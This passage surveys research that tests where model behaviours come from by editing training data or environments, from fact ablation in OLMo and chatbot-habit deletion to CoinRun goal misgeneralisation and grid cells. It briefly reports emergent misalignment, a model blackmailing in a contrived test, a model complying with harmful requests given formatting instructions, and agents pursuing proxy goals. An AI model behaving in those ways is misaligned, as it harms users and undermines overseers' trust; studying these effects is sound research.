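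They then used a second edit to explain a side effect of the first. On one set of harmless requests that a model should answer, accuracy had dropped by 44.1 points in cases where the correct answer was the fancier one. In 2,112 of the 74,508 training pairs, the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, which suggested a cause for the drop. The researchers reset those weights to 1 and retrained. The drop shrank to 13.3 points, while the gain on the cases that favoured plainer answers rose slightly, from 14.2 to 14.6 points.

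## Removing training examples to test where a behaviour comes from

The experiments on induction heads started from a component that researchers already understood. More often, a researcher starts from a behaviour, such as knowing a fact or refusing a request, and suspects that certain training examples produced it. To test this, the researcher can remove or rewrite those examples, retrain the model, and measure the behaviour again. The method has been informative for facts and grammar, but it has mostly failed for the general habits of chatbots.

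### Editing a short stretch of training

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) return to a checkpoint saved partway through training, edit the data that comes next, and retrain only over that stretch, so they don't have to train a model from scratch for every hypothesis. They use the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers released its checkpoints and its training data in the order the model saw it.

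Let $M_{t-1}$ and $M_t$ be two successive checkpoints and $D_t$ the data between them. The recipe has three stages.

1. Select test items on which $M_t$ shows the behaviour. For facts, the researchers chose questions that the model first answered correctly at $M_t$ and still answered correctly at later checkpoints, which leaves out many lucky guesses.
2. Find the documents in $D_t$ that match those items, using a rule that expresses the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that models learn a capital city from text that names both the city and the country, the rule picks documents containing both names.
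3. Edit the matching documents to make $D_t^{\text{int}}$, train from $M_{t-1}$ on the edited data, and compare the new checkpoint $M_t^{\text{int}}$ with $M_t$ on the selected items.

Everything else stays the same, including the order of the other documents and the learning rate. Nadkarni and colleagues count any measurable change in behaviour as a causal effect, so the edited text need not be the only cause of the behaviour.

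Their main case study used facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". They edited 500 training steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one, replacing each matching document with an unrelated one, almost always of the same length. Replacing documents that named both halves of a fact changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the selected facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either half changed 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents and suppressed learning completely.

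In both cases, accuracy on the other facts hardly changed, so the edits had not simply damaged the model. Moving matching documents from the next stretch of data into the current one had the opposite effect, and the model learned many, but not all, of the facts early.

Text that names both halves of a fact therefore helps a model learn it, but doesn't explain all of the learning. The model may already have learned part of the fact from earlier data, or may combine information from several documents. Removing every document that mentions Greece is a larger edit and harder to interpret, because it also removes most of what the model would have learned about the name "Greece" in that stretch of training.

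### Questions without a pair of names

Many exam questions can't be reduced to a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues matched documents to these questions with two search methods: BM25, which scores shared keywords, and DPR, which compares numerical representations of meaning. They replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. The table gives accuracy on the selected questions from three benchmarks, averaged over three runs.

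| Model | Benchmark | Retrained without edits | BM25 documents replaced | DPR documents replaced | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B | OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B | SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B | MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B | OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B | SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

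Keyword search found more effective documents than DPR every time. Neither method brought accuracy down to the baseline, perhaps because both are imprecise. GPT-5 judged samples of matched documents from all the researchers' studies of facts and found that only 9.8% to 61.3% contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the benchmark and the matching method.

The researchers selected these questions because the original model answered them all correctly. When they repeated the same stretch of training on the same data, accuracy was only 78.0% to 89.8%, as shown in the column for retraining without edits. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the variation to splitting the computation across many processors. If they had compared the edited runs with the original checkpoint, they would have mistaken 10 to 22 points of noise for an effect of the edit.

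The recipe also allows much finer edits. The researchers swapped the gender of the pronouns in text that mentioned a stereotyped profession, which changed at most 0.7% of the training tokens. They then asked the models who the pronoun refers to in sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design". The swap reduced bias towards stereotyped answers in both sizes of model, for both male-dominated and female-dominated professions.

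### Using removal to test a probe

Removing text can also test a claim about what a network's activations represent. Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier, to read some property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry information correlated with that property, but the information might be about something else.

Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021) faced this problem in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, which studies a property of meaning called monotonicity. "Mary didn't eat cookies" implies "Mary didn't eat chocolate cookies". Linguists call the position of "cookies" downward monotone because replacing the word with a more specific term keeps the sentence true. Without the negation, the inference is reversed, and "Mary ate chocolate cookies" implies "Mary ate cookies". Words such as "any" and "ever", called negative polarity items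 (NPIs), are mostly acceptable only in downward-monotone positions, so "Mary didn't eat any cookies" is fine but "Mary ate any cookies" is not.

The researchers trained five recurrent language models (an older design than the transformer) on 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. A probe distinguished the two kinds of position with 97% accuracy. But its input was the activations just before a negative polarity item, so it might have detected only that the model was predicting a word like "any".

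To find out, Jumelet and colleagues deleted every sentence containing any of 40 negative polarity items and trained five new models. These models could not have learned where to expect the deleted words, but the probe still reached 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers trained the probe on eight types of sentence and tested it on a ninth. The deletion changed accuracy only moderately there too, lowering it from 93% to 88% for adverbs such as "rarely" and raising it from 81% to 89% for conditionals. The probe's success therefore can't be explained by the models having learned where these words occur. As Jumelet and colleagues acknowledge, this does not show that the models use the property to draw inferences, since they may have grouped the sentences by some other shared feature.

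In a second set of edits, the researchers removed negative polarity items from one type of sentence at a time. For example, one corpus kept "Mary rarely ate cookies" but not "Mary rarely ate any cookies". They trained three models on each of nine such corpora and tested whether the models gave "any" or "ever" a higher probability in the right context than in the wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. The drop in accuracy on the affected sentences ranged from 2 points for embedded questions (85% to 83%) to 15 points for conditionals (80% to 65%). The models had evidently generalised from the other eight types.

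The internal evidence weakened more. Before the edit, the probe for phrases like "no teacher" used nearly the same direction in activation space as the model used to predict negative polarity items. When Jumelet and colleagues ranked all 50,000 vocabulary words by similarity to the probe, these items had a median rank of 16 before the edit and 622 after it. The later rank is still far better than chance, but the drop is larger than the "slight" one they describe.

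### Learning a construction from its relatives

English speakers accept "a beautiful five days in Texas" even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) asked whether a model has to see this rare construction to learn it. They found 2,448 examples in a corpus of 100 million words, about 0.02% of its sentences, and removed them all. They repeated other text to keep the amount of training equal and trained three small transformers on each version of the corpus.

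They scored a phrase $C$ by

$$\text{SLOR}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{prefix})}{p_u(C)},$$

where $p_m$ is the model's probability for the phrase in context, $p_u$ is the probability from word frequencies alone, and $|C|$ is the length of the phrase. Dividing by $p_u$ prevents the edit from changing scores merely by making some words rarer. The model passed a test item if it scored the correct phrase above all four corrupted versions, such as "a five beautiful days" and "beautiful five days".

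Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of 2,027 items, and models that had never seen the construction passed 47%. Misra and Mahowald calculate chance as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four involve the same correct phrase, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. The 47% is well above that too. Models trained with the examples rearranged into an ungrammatical order ("five beautiful a days") learned that order less well, scoring 37% on the equivalent test, even though they had seen it more than 2,000 times.

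The search may have missed some examples, since it found 17 of 18 in a hand-checked sample. Misra and Mahowald simulated this problem by replacing 300 of the real examples with versions in an ungrammatical word order. They found that this many stray examples made almost no difference to what the models learned.

The next question was which other text had taught the construction. The researchers removed several candidates along with the construction itself:

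- 15,781 sentences with phrases like "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect.
- 55,373 sentences with phrases like "a few days", and a broader set of 62,744 that also included sentences like "six months is a long time", had large effects. Both treat a plural measurement as a single unit.
- 571,874 sentences, removed so that adjectives and numbers followed "a" or "an" equally often, also had a large effect.

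Removing 571,874 random sentences that contained none of these patterns did less harm, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the results. When Misra and Mahowald kept the rare construction in the corpus, removing its relatives mattered much less. The training data has the same kind of redundancy that complicates ablation in models.

### Seven habits of a chatbot

Chatbots acquire many unplanned habits, and developers would like to remove the unwanted ones by deleting the training examples that cause them. In 2026, Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda, tested this approach on OLMo 3, a later model in the OLMo family. Its developers first trained it on general text, then on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning (mid-training), and then on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning).

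Rosser and Lee repeated the last stage on a small scale. They took the 7-billion-parameter model from the end of mid-training and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official set. To save compute they used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They chose seven behaviours that were more common after fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other heavy formatting
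- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour they wrote 100 questions, and another language model graded the answers. They then used four kinds of method to rank the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to the behaviour. A probe scored each example by how closely the model's activations on it resembled those on text showing the behaviour. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read every example and scored it. An activation method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on the example and on questions that bring out the behaviour. A gradient method used an influence function with the EK-FAC approximation,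 which Chen, Luo and Pan also used for induction heads.

The researchers deleted the top 10% or 25% of examples in each ranking, retrained, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. For six of the seven behaviours, targeted deletion was mostly no better than random deletion and often worse. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet deleting the 10% ranked highest for that behaviour did not make the model produce such phrases less often.

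Deleting the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the training run had failed. The resulting model scored like the mid-trained model on every other behaviour too, and had barely learned to act as an assistant. The researchers also deleted examples in successive steps using the judge's ranking for the habit of presenting both sides, and that behaviour declined no faster than with random deletion.

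Rosser and Lee removed all the asterisks that mark bold text from the training examples, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. This is their most surprising result, because bold text is easy to find and should have been the easiest case. It is also the result that most needs replication.

They also removed nearly all the training examples, fine-tuning the mid-trained model only on coding problems or only on reasoning and science problems. Most of the behaviours still appeared, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. Bold text and validation of feelings were weaker in these models, and refusal did not increase.

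Refusal was also the one behaviour that targeted deletion clearly reduced, and the judge and the probe were best at finding the examples. Rosser and Lee then ran the test in reverse. They took the 25% of examples ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding-only training set. Refusal returned and was more frequent than in the model trained without the top 10%. Together, the two edits are good evidence that these examples teach refusal. A comparison with adding the same number of random examples would strengthen that evidence, since ordinary conversations might also restore some refusal.

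### A control with a known cause

A null result is weak evidence if the methods would have missed a real cause. Rosser and Lee checked whether the methods could find one using emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of harmful example makes a model give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, used each method to choose 6,000 examples to delete, and retrained the model. They measured misalignment from 100 answers to each of eight questions.

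| Method of choosing what to delete | Harmful examples deleted | Harmful examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |
| Known source | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe removed most or all of the misalignment, and the activation method removed about two-thirds. This rules out the explanation that these three methods, or the procedure for deleting and retraining, do not work at all. EK-FAC's advantage over random deletion is so small that it could be sampling error with 800 answers, so its failure on the seven behaviours is weak evidence about where they came from.

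The control was also much easier than the main experiment. Half of the examples were harmful, the researchers deleted half of the data, and financial advice is easy to tell from general conversation. Finding 50 examples among 25,000 is much harder. The researchers may have made it harder still by telling the judge to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. Those instructions worked for risky financial advice, but they could have led the judge to rank explicit statements that feelings are valid below many other examples. Deleting all the examples that contain the word "feeling", about 1.2% of the total, would be a simple check.

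### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee think the null result occurred mainly because fine-tuning did not create most of these behaviours. A stage of training teaches a behaviour if the model could not readily produce it beforehand, and elicits it if the model had already acquired it and the training only makes it appear more often.

A simple calculation shows why elicited behaviours resist deletion. Suppose a behaviour appears only when the model is acting as an assistant. Its overall frequency is then

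$$P(\text{behaviour}) = P(\text{assistant}) \times P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{assistant}).$$

In Rosser and Lee's tests, the mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time and the fine-tuned model 49%. Suppose 60% of each model's assistant answers presented both sides (an invented figure). The behaviour would then rise from 8.7% to 29.4% of all answers, even though fine-tuning had taught the model nothing about presenting both sides. Any examples that teach the model to answer as an assistant, including coding problems, would cause this rise, so deleting the examples that present both sides would barely reduce it.

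If this account is right, the mid-trained model should show the behaviours whenever something other than training puts it into the role of an assistant. Rosser and Lee started the model's reasoning with "Okay," and counted only usable answers. All the behaviours moved towards their fine-tuned levels, and some reached them. A gap remained for bold text, validation of feelings and refusal, the same three that coding examples had failed to bring out fully. In another test, they cut off answers from the official fine-tuned model just before a behaviour appeared and had both models continue. Again, most behaviours seemed to be present already in the mid-trained model, while validation of feelings and refusal seemed new.

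This account does not easily explain validation of feelings, which fine-tuning apparently taught but deletion did not remove. Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning does teach the behaviours, but through a faint signal spread across nearly all the examples. A warm or careful tone in thousands of answers might teach a model to validate feelings even if none of those answers contains a validating phrase. Training on coding problems alone does not distinguish the two explanations, because the coding answers might carry the same signal.

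One way to separate them is to start from a model with less to elicit. Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the version of OLMo 3 from before mid-training, for four times as long. It developed mostly the same behaviours, but deletion worked somewhat better, especially for validation of feelings at 10%, and coding examples alone produced less of the full set of behaviours. The elicitation account predicts both changes, but they were modest, and models that showed less of a behaviour were often worse assistants in general.

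Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning, which used LoRA and 1% of the data, was strong enough to bring out existing behaviours but too weak to teach many new ones. The official model gives usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as Rosser and Lee's version. With 100 questions per behaviour, the experiment could also have missed modest effects. Repeating the deletions with full fine-tuning, the whole dataset and several seeds would show whether targeted deletion beats random deletion when training teaches the model more.

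Successful deletions elsewhere fit the distinction fairly well. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* studied a version of OLMo 2 that complied with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The model from the previous stage of training refused the same requests, so the new stage had introduced the fault, and the researchers traced it to particular training examples. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes models trained from the start on data with text about biological threats filtered out, so no earlier stage could have been a source of that knowledge. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of papers about biological threats, these models performed noticeably worse on the subject than ordinary ones.

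### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Changing which model wrote the training answers, while keeping the prompts the same, gives stronger evidence about what fine-tuning contributes. In Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (2026), researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the OLMo 3 dataset, using different sets of answers. One set came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and another was the set OLMo's developers had used, which other models had written.

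Two unwanted traits depended on which model wrote the training answers: date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both appeared after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on OLMo's, so neither trait was fixed before fine-tuning. A third trait, expressing distress when a user repeatedly says an answer is wrong, depended little on which model wrote the answers.

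To find which prompts mattered for date confusion, the researchers then picked out 734 where at least one answer mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to those prompts and OLMo's answers to the rest produced the confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But deleting the 734 prompts from the Gemini training set left the model almost as confused as before. The same pattern held for blackmail with the 540 prompts that involved role-play.

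Deletion leaves the model without instruction on how to handle dates. The model may still learn the behaviour from milder versions of the trait in the remaining Gemini answers, or infer it from the general kind of assistant those answers suggest. A replacement answer shows the model what to do instead. Google DeepMind's researchers compare replacement to activation patching and deletion to zero ablation. Luo, Wang and colleagues similarly found that rewriting answers changed refusal, while deleting them did not.

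Replacement is also ambiguous, because OLMo's answers about dates may teach a model to accept the date it is given, which could suppress confusion regardless of its cause. The reverse edit is better evidence about origin, since the 734 Gemini answers produced the trait in a model that otherwise learned only from OLMo's. But the trait also survives when those answers are deleted, so they are one sufficient source of it among several in the Gemini data.

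## Changing the environment in which a reinforcement learning agent is trained

In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions help determine its experience, so changing a level, an object or a reward also changes what the agent sees later in training. By contrast, when a researcher deletes documents from a language model's training data, the remaining documents stay the same.

An agent chooses its actions with a policy, a network that reads the current state $s_t$ and gives a probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ to each action $a_t$. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ is

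$$p(\tau) = p_E(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; p_E(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The experimenter sets the terms marked $E$, which describe where episodes begin and how the environment responds to actions. The other terms come from the policy and change throughout training. A new reward alters none of these terms directly, but it changes how training updates $\theta$, and therefore later episodes. Suppose an agent turns left at a fork half the time, and a researcher adds a reward on the left. If training raises the probability of turning left to 0.9, the agent turns right in 10% of episodes instead of 50%, so it gets a fifth as much practice with whatever is on the right.

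In the video game CoinRun, an episode ends when the agent reaches the coin. If a researcher moves the coin from the end of a level to the middle, the agent learns that coins can be in the middle, but once it reliably reaches the coin, it also stops seeing the second half of that level.

### Blinding an agent to buzzsaws

In the game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a program-generated level and runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to a coin at the right. In 2020, researchers tried both kinds of test on CoinRun. They edited the weights of a trained agent, and they changed the levels on which new agents trained.

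The main agent trained for about 2 billion time steps and failed about 1 in 200 levels. It received only the current frame as input and produced two outputs, a policy and a value, which is an estimate of future reward. The coin was the only source of reward, so the value was roughly the agent's chance of completing the level, with a small discount for delay.

The researchers looked for object detectors in the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They used attribution, which estimates how much each activation contributed to an output, and combined the layer's channels into a few features. Some features seemed to respond to buzzsaws, others to enemies or coins. The researchers then edited the weights by hand to blind the agent to the buzzsaw feature and, in a separate edit, to enemies moving left. The table shows the percentage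 of 10,000 levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent and levels | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to miss buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to miss enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

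The first edit increased only failures from buzzsaws. This supports the content claim that the feature represents buzzsaws and the use claim that the agent relies on the feature to avoid them. The second edit's effect was slightly less specific, perhaps because enemies can change direction.

The last row shows how often the agent would fail if it could not see buzzsaws at all. The weight edit raised the failure rate by only 39% as much. Repeating the edit brought this to about 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, so the network must have other ways to detect buzzsaws. Without the invisible buzzsaws for comparison, the rise from 0.37% to 12.76% might have suggested that the edit had left the agent completely unable to see buzzsaws.

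### Training on more levels

The researchers edited the training environment by varying the number of different levels from 100 to 100,000. They trained two agents at each setting and measured how many unseen levels each could complete. Two researchers independently scored eight features per agent. A feature scored well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value in a way that made sense. The table shows results averaged over the two agents and, for interpretability, over both researchers' scores.

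| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Interpretability score | Lowest and highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8%–52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3%–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0%–21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8%–45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8%–90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0%–90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0%–96.3% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of their own training levels. When an agent was trained on only 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly during an episode, as if it had memorised how long each level lasts. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

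The researchers proposed a diversity hypothesis to explain the trend: a network usually develops understandable features at one level of abstraction, such as whole objects, when, and only when, its training examples vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. Consistent with the hypothesis, the researchers found understandable features for objects, but not for fine visual detail or overall strategy. In their account, an agent trained on a few game levels can memorise them, while an agent trained on many has to learn features that work on new ones.

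The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven". The scoring was subjective, and one researcher gave an agent trained on 100 levels 52.5% while the other gave it 8.8%. They also weren't fully blind to the number of levels, since a smooth value curve was a clue, and they stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear. In another edit to the training environment, they trained agents on randomly generated artwork, sometimes with added visual noise, hoping to improve feature visualisation, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. The extra visual variety made no noticeable difference, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis.

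The scores also only partly fit the proposed explanation. Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, performance on unseen levels rose by 11 points, but interpretability did not improve. Better generalisation may therefore be necessary for understandable features but not sufficient.

Editing an agent's weights and varying its training levels test different claims, so neither confirms the other. The weight edit shows what that one agent uses, while varying the levels tests a claim about where understandable features come from in general. To find out where the buzzsaw feature came from, a researcher could make buzzsaws harmless in training and check whether the feature still forms. The agent would see buzzsaws just as often but would have no reason to avoid them.

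### Moving the coin

Ordinary CoinRun levels cannot show whether an agent pursues the coin or simply runs right, because the coin is always at the right-hand end. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) separated the two possibilities by training agents on these levels, then testing them with the coin at a random reachable position. The agents still dodged obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but pursues something other than the goal that earned reward in training.

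They then varied the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin. Placing it randomly in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often agents missed the coin and ran to the end, and altering more levels reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) instead placed every coin in the rightmost 20% of the level. Their agent also learned to reach coins anywhere in a level, including where it had never seen one in training.

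Both training edits support the origin claim that the coin's fixed position produced the rightward habit. They are weaker evidence of what the original agent pursued, because the retrained agents are different agents. Moving the coin at test time tests the original agent's goal more directly.

Even the test-time result needs a baseline, because an agent running right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, an agent trained with fixed coins collected 59.13% of moved ones, while a program that randomly cycled through three rightward moves collected 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuit of the coin. Langosco and colleagues instead compared their agents with how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin slightly less often,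 so it may have had a weak influence on them.

The original training levels also fit goals other than "run right", such as reaching the wall behind the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested this goal by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that estimates value, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. In a separate test on 950 images, showing or hiding the coin made no significant difference to the estimated value. Apparently, the policy had learned to move right and the critic to associate the wall with high value, so they had learned different substitutes for the coin.

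This complicates the interpretation of the coin feature in the 2020 agent. On ordinary levels, attribution suggested that seeing the coin raised the agent's value estimate. But in the moved-coin experiments, the same agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the coin was away from the wall, attribution generally no longer showed it raising the value estimate. The original finding may have been correct for the levels the researchers used, but it did not show that the agent would pursue a coin anywhere else.

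Fixing one ambiguity also does not remove the others. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, following colour over shape. Every rewarded object had been both yellow and a line, so the training environment did not favour either cue.

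### Cheese in a maze

In a different maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese. When the cheese was always in the top-right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a larger region around the corner. Larger regions made agents better at finding cheese elsewhere, but the agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large. This response is weaker than in CoinRun, but even the altered mazes kept the cheese near the corner, so heading there first remained a good strategy.

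In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of one of these agents, which had been trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. They tested it in mazes where the route to the cheese and the route to the corner separate at a point they call the decision square. In 5,239 mazes with cheese outside the training region, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

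Whether it did so depended on the maze. Three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. An agent that only sought the quickest route to the cheese would not need straight-line distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has at least two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and that nearby cheese tends to activate the first.

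They looked for the cheese goal in a 128-channel layer about halfway through the network. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to positions in the maze. By eye, they found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. They then replaced these channels' activity with their activity from other mazes. In 200 mazes, the swap changed the agent's most likely move at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

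The channels therefore carry mainly the location of the cheese, which the agent uses. But the 11% shows that they also carry something else. A second test, which averaged the change in action probabilities over whole mazes, gave a smaller contrast.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

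Mini and colleagues describe these numbers as somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate.

They could also redirect the agent by changing a single activation out of 32,768. Setting one position in channel 55 to +5.5 often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they took the probability of each correct move on the direct path to the target and calculated the geometric mean,

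$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}.$$

On 13 × 13 mazes with no cheese, $P$ averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving real cheese to the target worked better than either edit, so the network must use other information about the cheese. Redirecting the agent was harder when the target was far from its usual route to the top right.

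In another experiment, they recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference from the layer's activity while the agent moved. The agent then often behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the difference did not make it pursue cheese more. A similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the agent to the corner when added, but did not keep it away when subtracted.

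The internal and behavioural evidence both indicate that this agent pursues the cheese in some situations and the corner in others. Agents trained with other cheese regions provide behavioural evidence about where the two goals came from. Mini and colleagues report that agents trained with regions of 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares. All 13 agents trained with larger regions, from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15, were still less likely to go for the cheese when it was farther from the corner. So varying the cheese's position during training seems to have led agents to pursue cheese to some extent, without removing the corner's influence.

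But Mini and colleagues compared these other agents only by behaviour, and did not test whether the cheese-tracking channels also depend on the training region. The obvious agent to test is the one trained with cheese in a single square, since it had no need to locate the cheese. If that agent lacks the channels, varied cheese positions probably produced them. If it has them, the network may detect the cheese without using its location to choose where to go. Training several networks per region with different seeds would help, because with only one per region, a difference could be due to chance.

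A later study suggests how much the representation may vary. Researchers trained an agent to collect keys of three colours and then a gem. They found that the same channels responded to all of these targets at different levels of activity, and found none reserved for a particular target. The agent normally went for the blue key first 93% of the time, but adding a constant to every activation in one layer made it go for the green key first 94% of the time. Having several goals could explain the difference from the cheese agent, but the new network also had 5 convolutional layers instead of 15 and trained for longer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the environment.

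### Grid cells and the training target

A dispute in neuroscience over neural networks trained to navigate shows why it matters which part of training a researcher changes. Grid cells are neurons in the brains of mammals that fire when the animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a hexagonal lattice. Many neuroscientists think they support path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues reported in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks trained to path integrate also develop grid cells if their activity cannot be negative. This looks like a claim about the origin of grid cells, that learning the navigation task produces them.

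These networks learn from movements that the researcher supplies, whereas agents generate their own data. At each step, the network receives a velocity and has to output its position in some code. The code could be a pair of coordinates, or the activity of many output units that each respond near one location, like place cells in the brain. The code is part of the training data, and the researcher can change it without changing the task.

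For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks with different codes, architectures and training settings. Most learned to track position to within 10 cm in a 2.2-metre square, but few developed anything like grid cells, even by a lenient standard that required only one unit with a high enough score for hexagonal symmetry.

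Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the output units encoded position. They did not appear when the units encoded coordinates, or when each unit had a simple Gaussian bump of activity around one location. They did appear with a particular bump surrounded by a ring of inhibition, which the researchers call a difference of softmaxes. When the researchers gave the output units bumps of several sizes in several places, which is closer to real place cells, the networks tracked position just as well but had no grid cells.

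A short calculation shows how the code can produce a lattice. Any pattern of activity across space is a sum of waves, and a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ contains waves of frequency $k$ in proportion to $e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2}$. This is largest at $k=0$, so no particular spacing stands out. Now subtract a second bump that is twice as wide and has the same total activity. The result contains waves in proportion to

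$$F(k) = e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}.$$

This is zero at $k=0$ and largest when $\sigma^2k^2 = \tfrac{2}{3}\ln 4 \approx 0.92$, a wave that repeats every $6.5\sigma$. A network with limited capacity does best to represent the strongest waves in its target, and three such waves at 60-degree angles add up to a hexagonal lattice. The researcher therefore sets the grid spacing by choosing $\sigma$, and Schaeffer and colleagues did find that wider bumps gave wider grids. Almost every network had a single grid spacing, whereas the brain has several, each about 1.4 times the next smaller one.

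The theory did not predict every outcome, since most networks within the range of inhibitory surrounds where it allowed grids still had no grids. In one dense search of that range, only 1 of 1,086 networks scored higher than the networks trained on the difference of softmaxes, and two others that differed from that one only in random seed scored poorly.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that this missed their point. They had objected that published papers credited path integration with an effect that came from the target code, not that the networks needed careful tuning.

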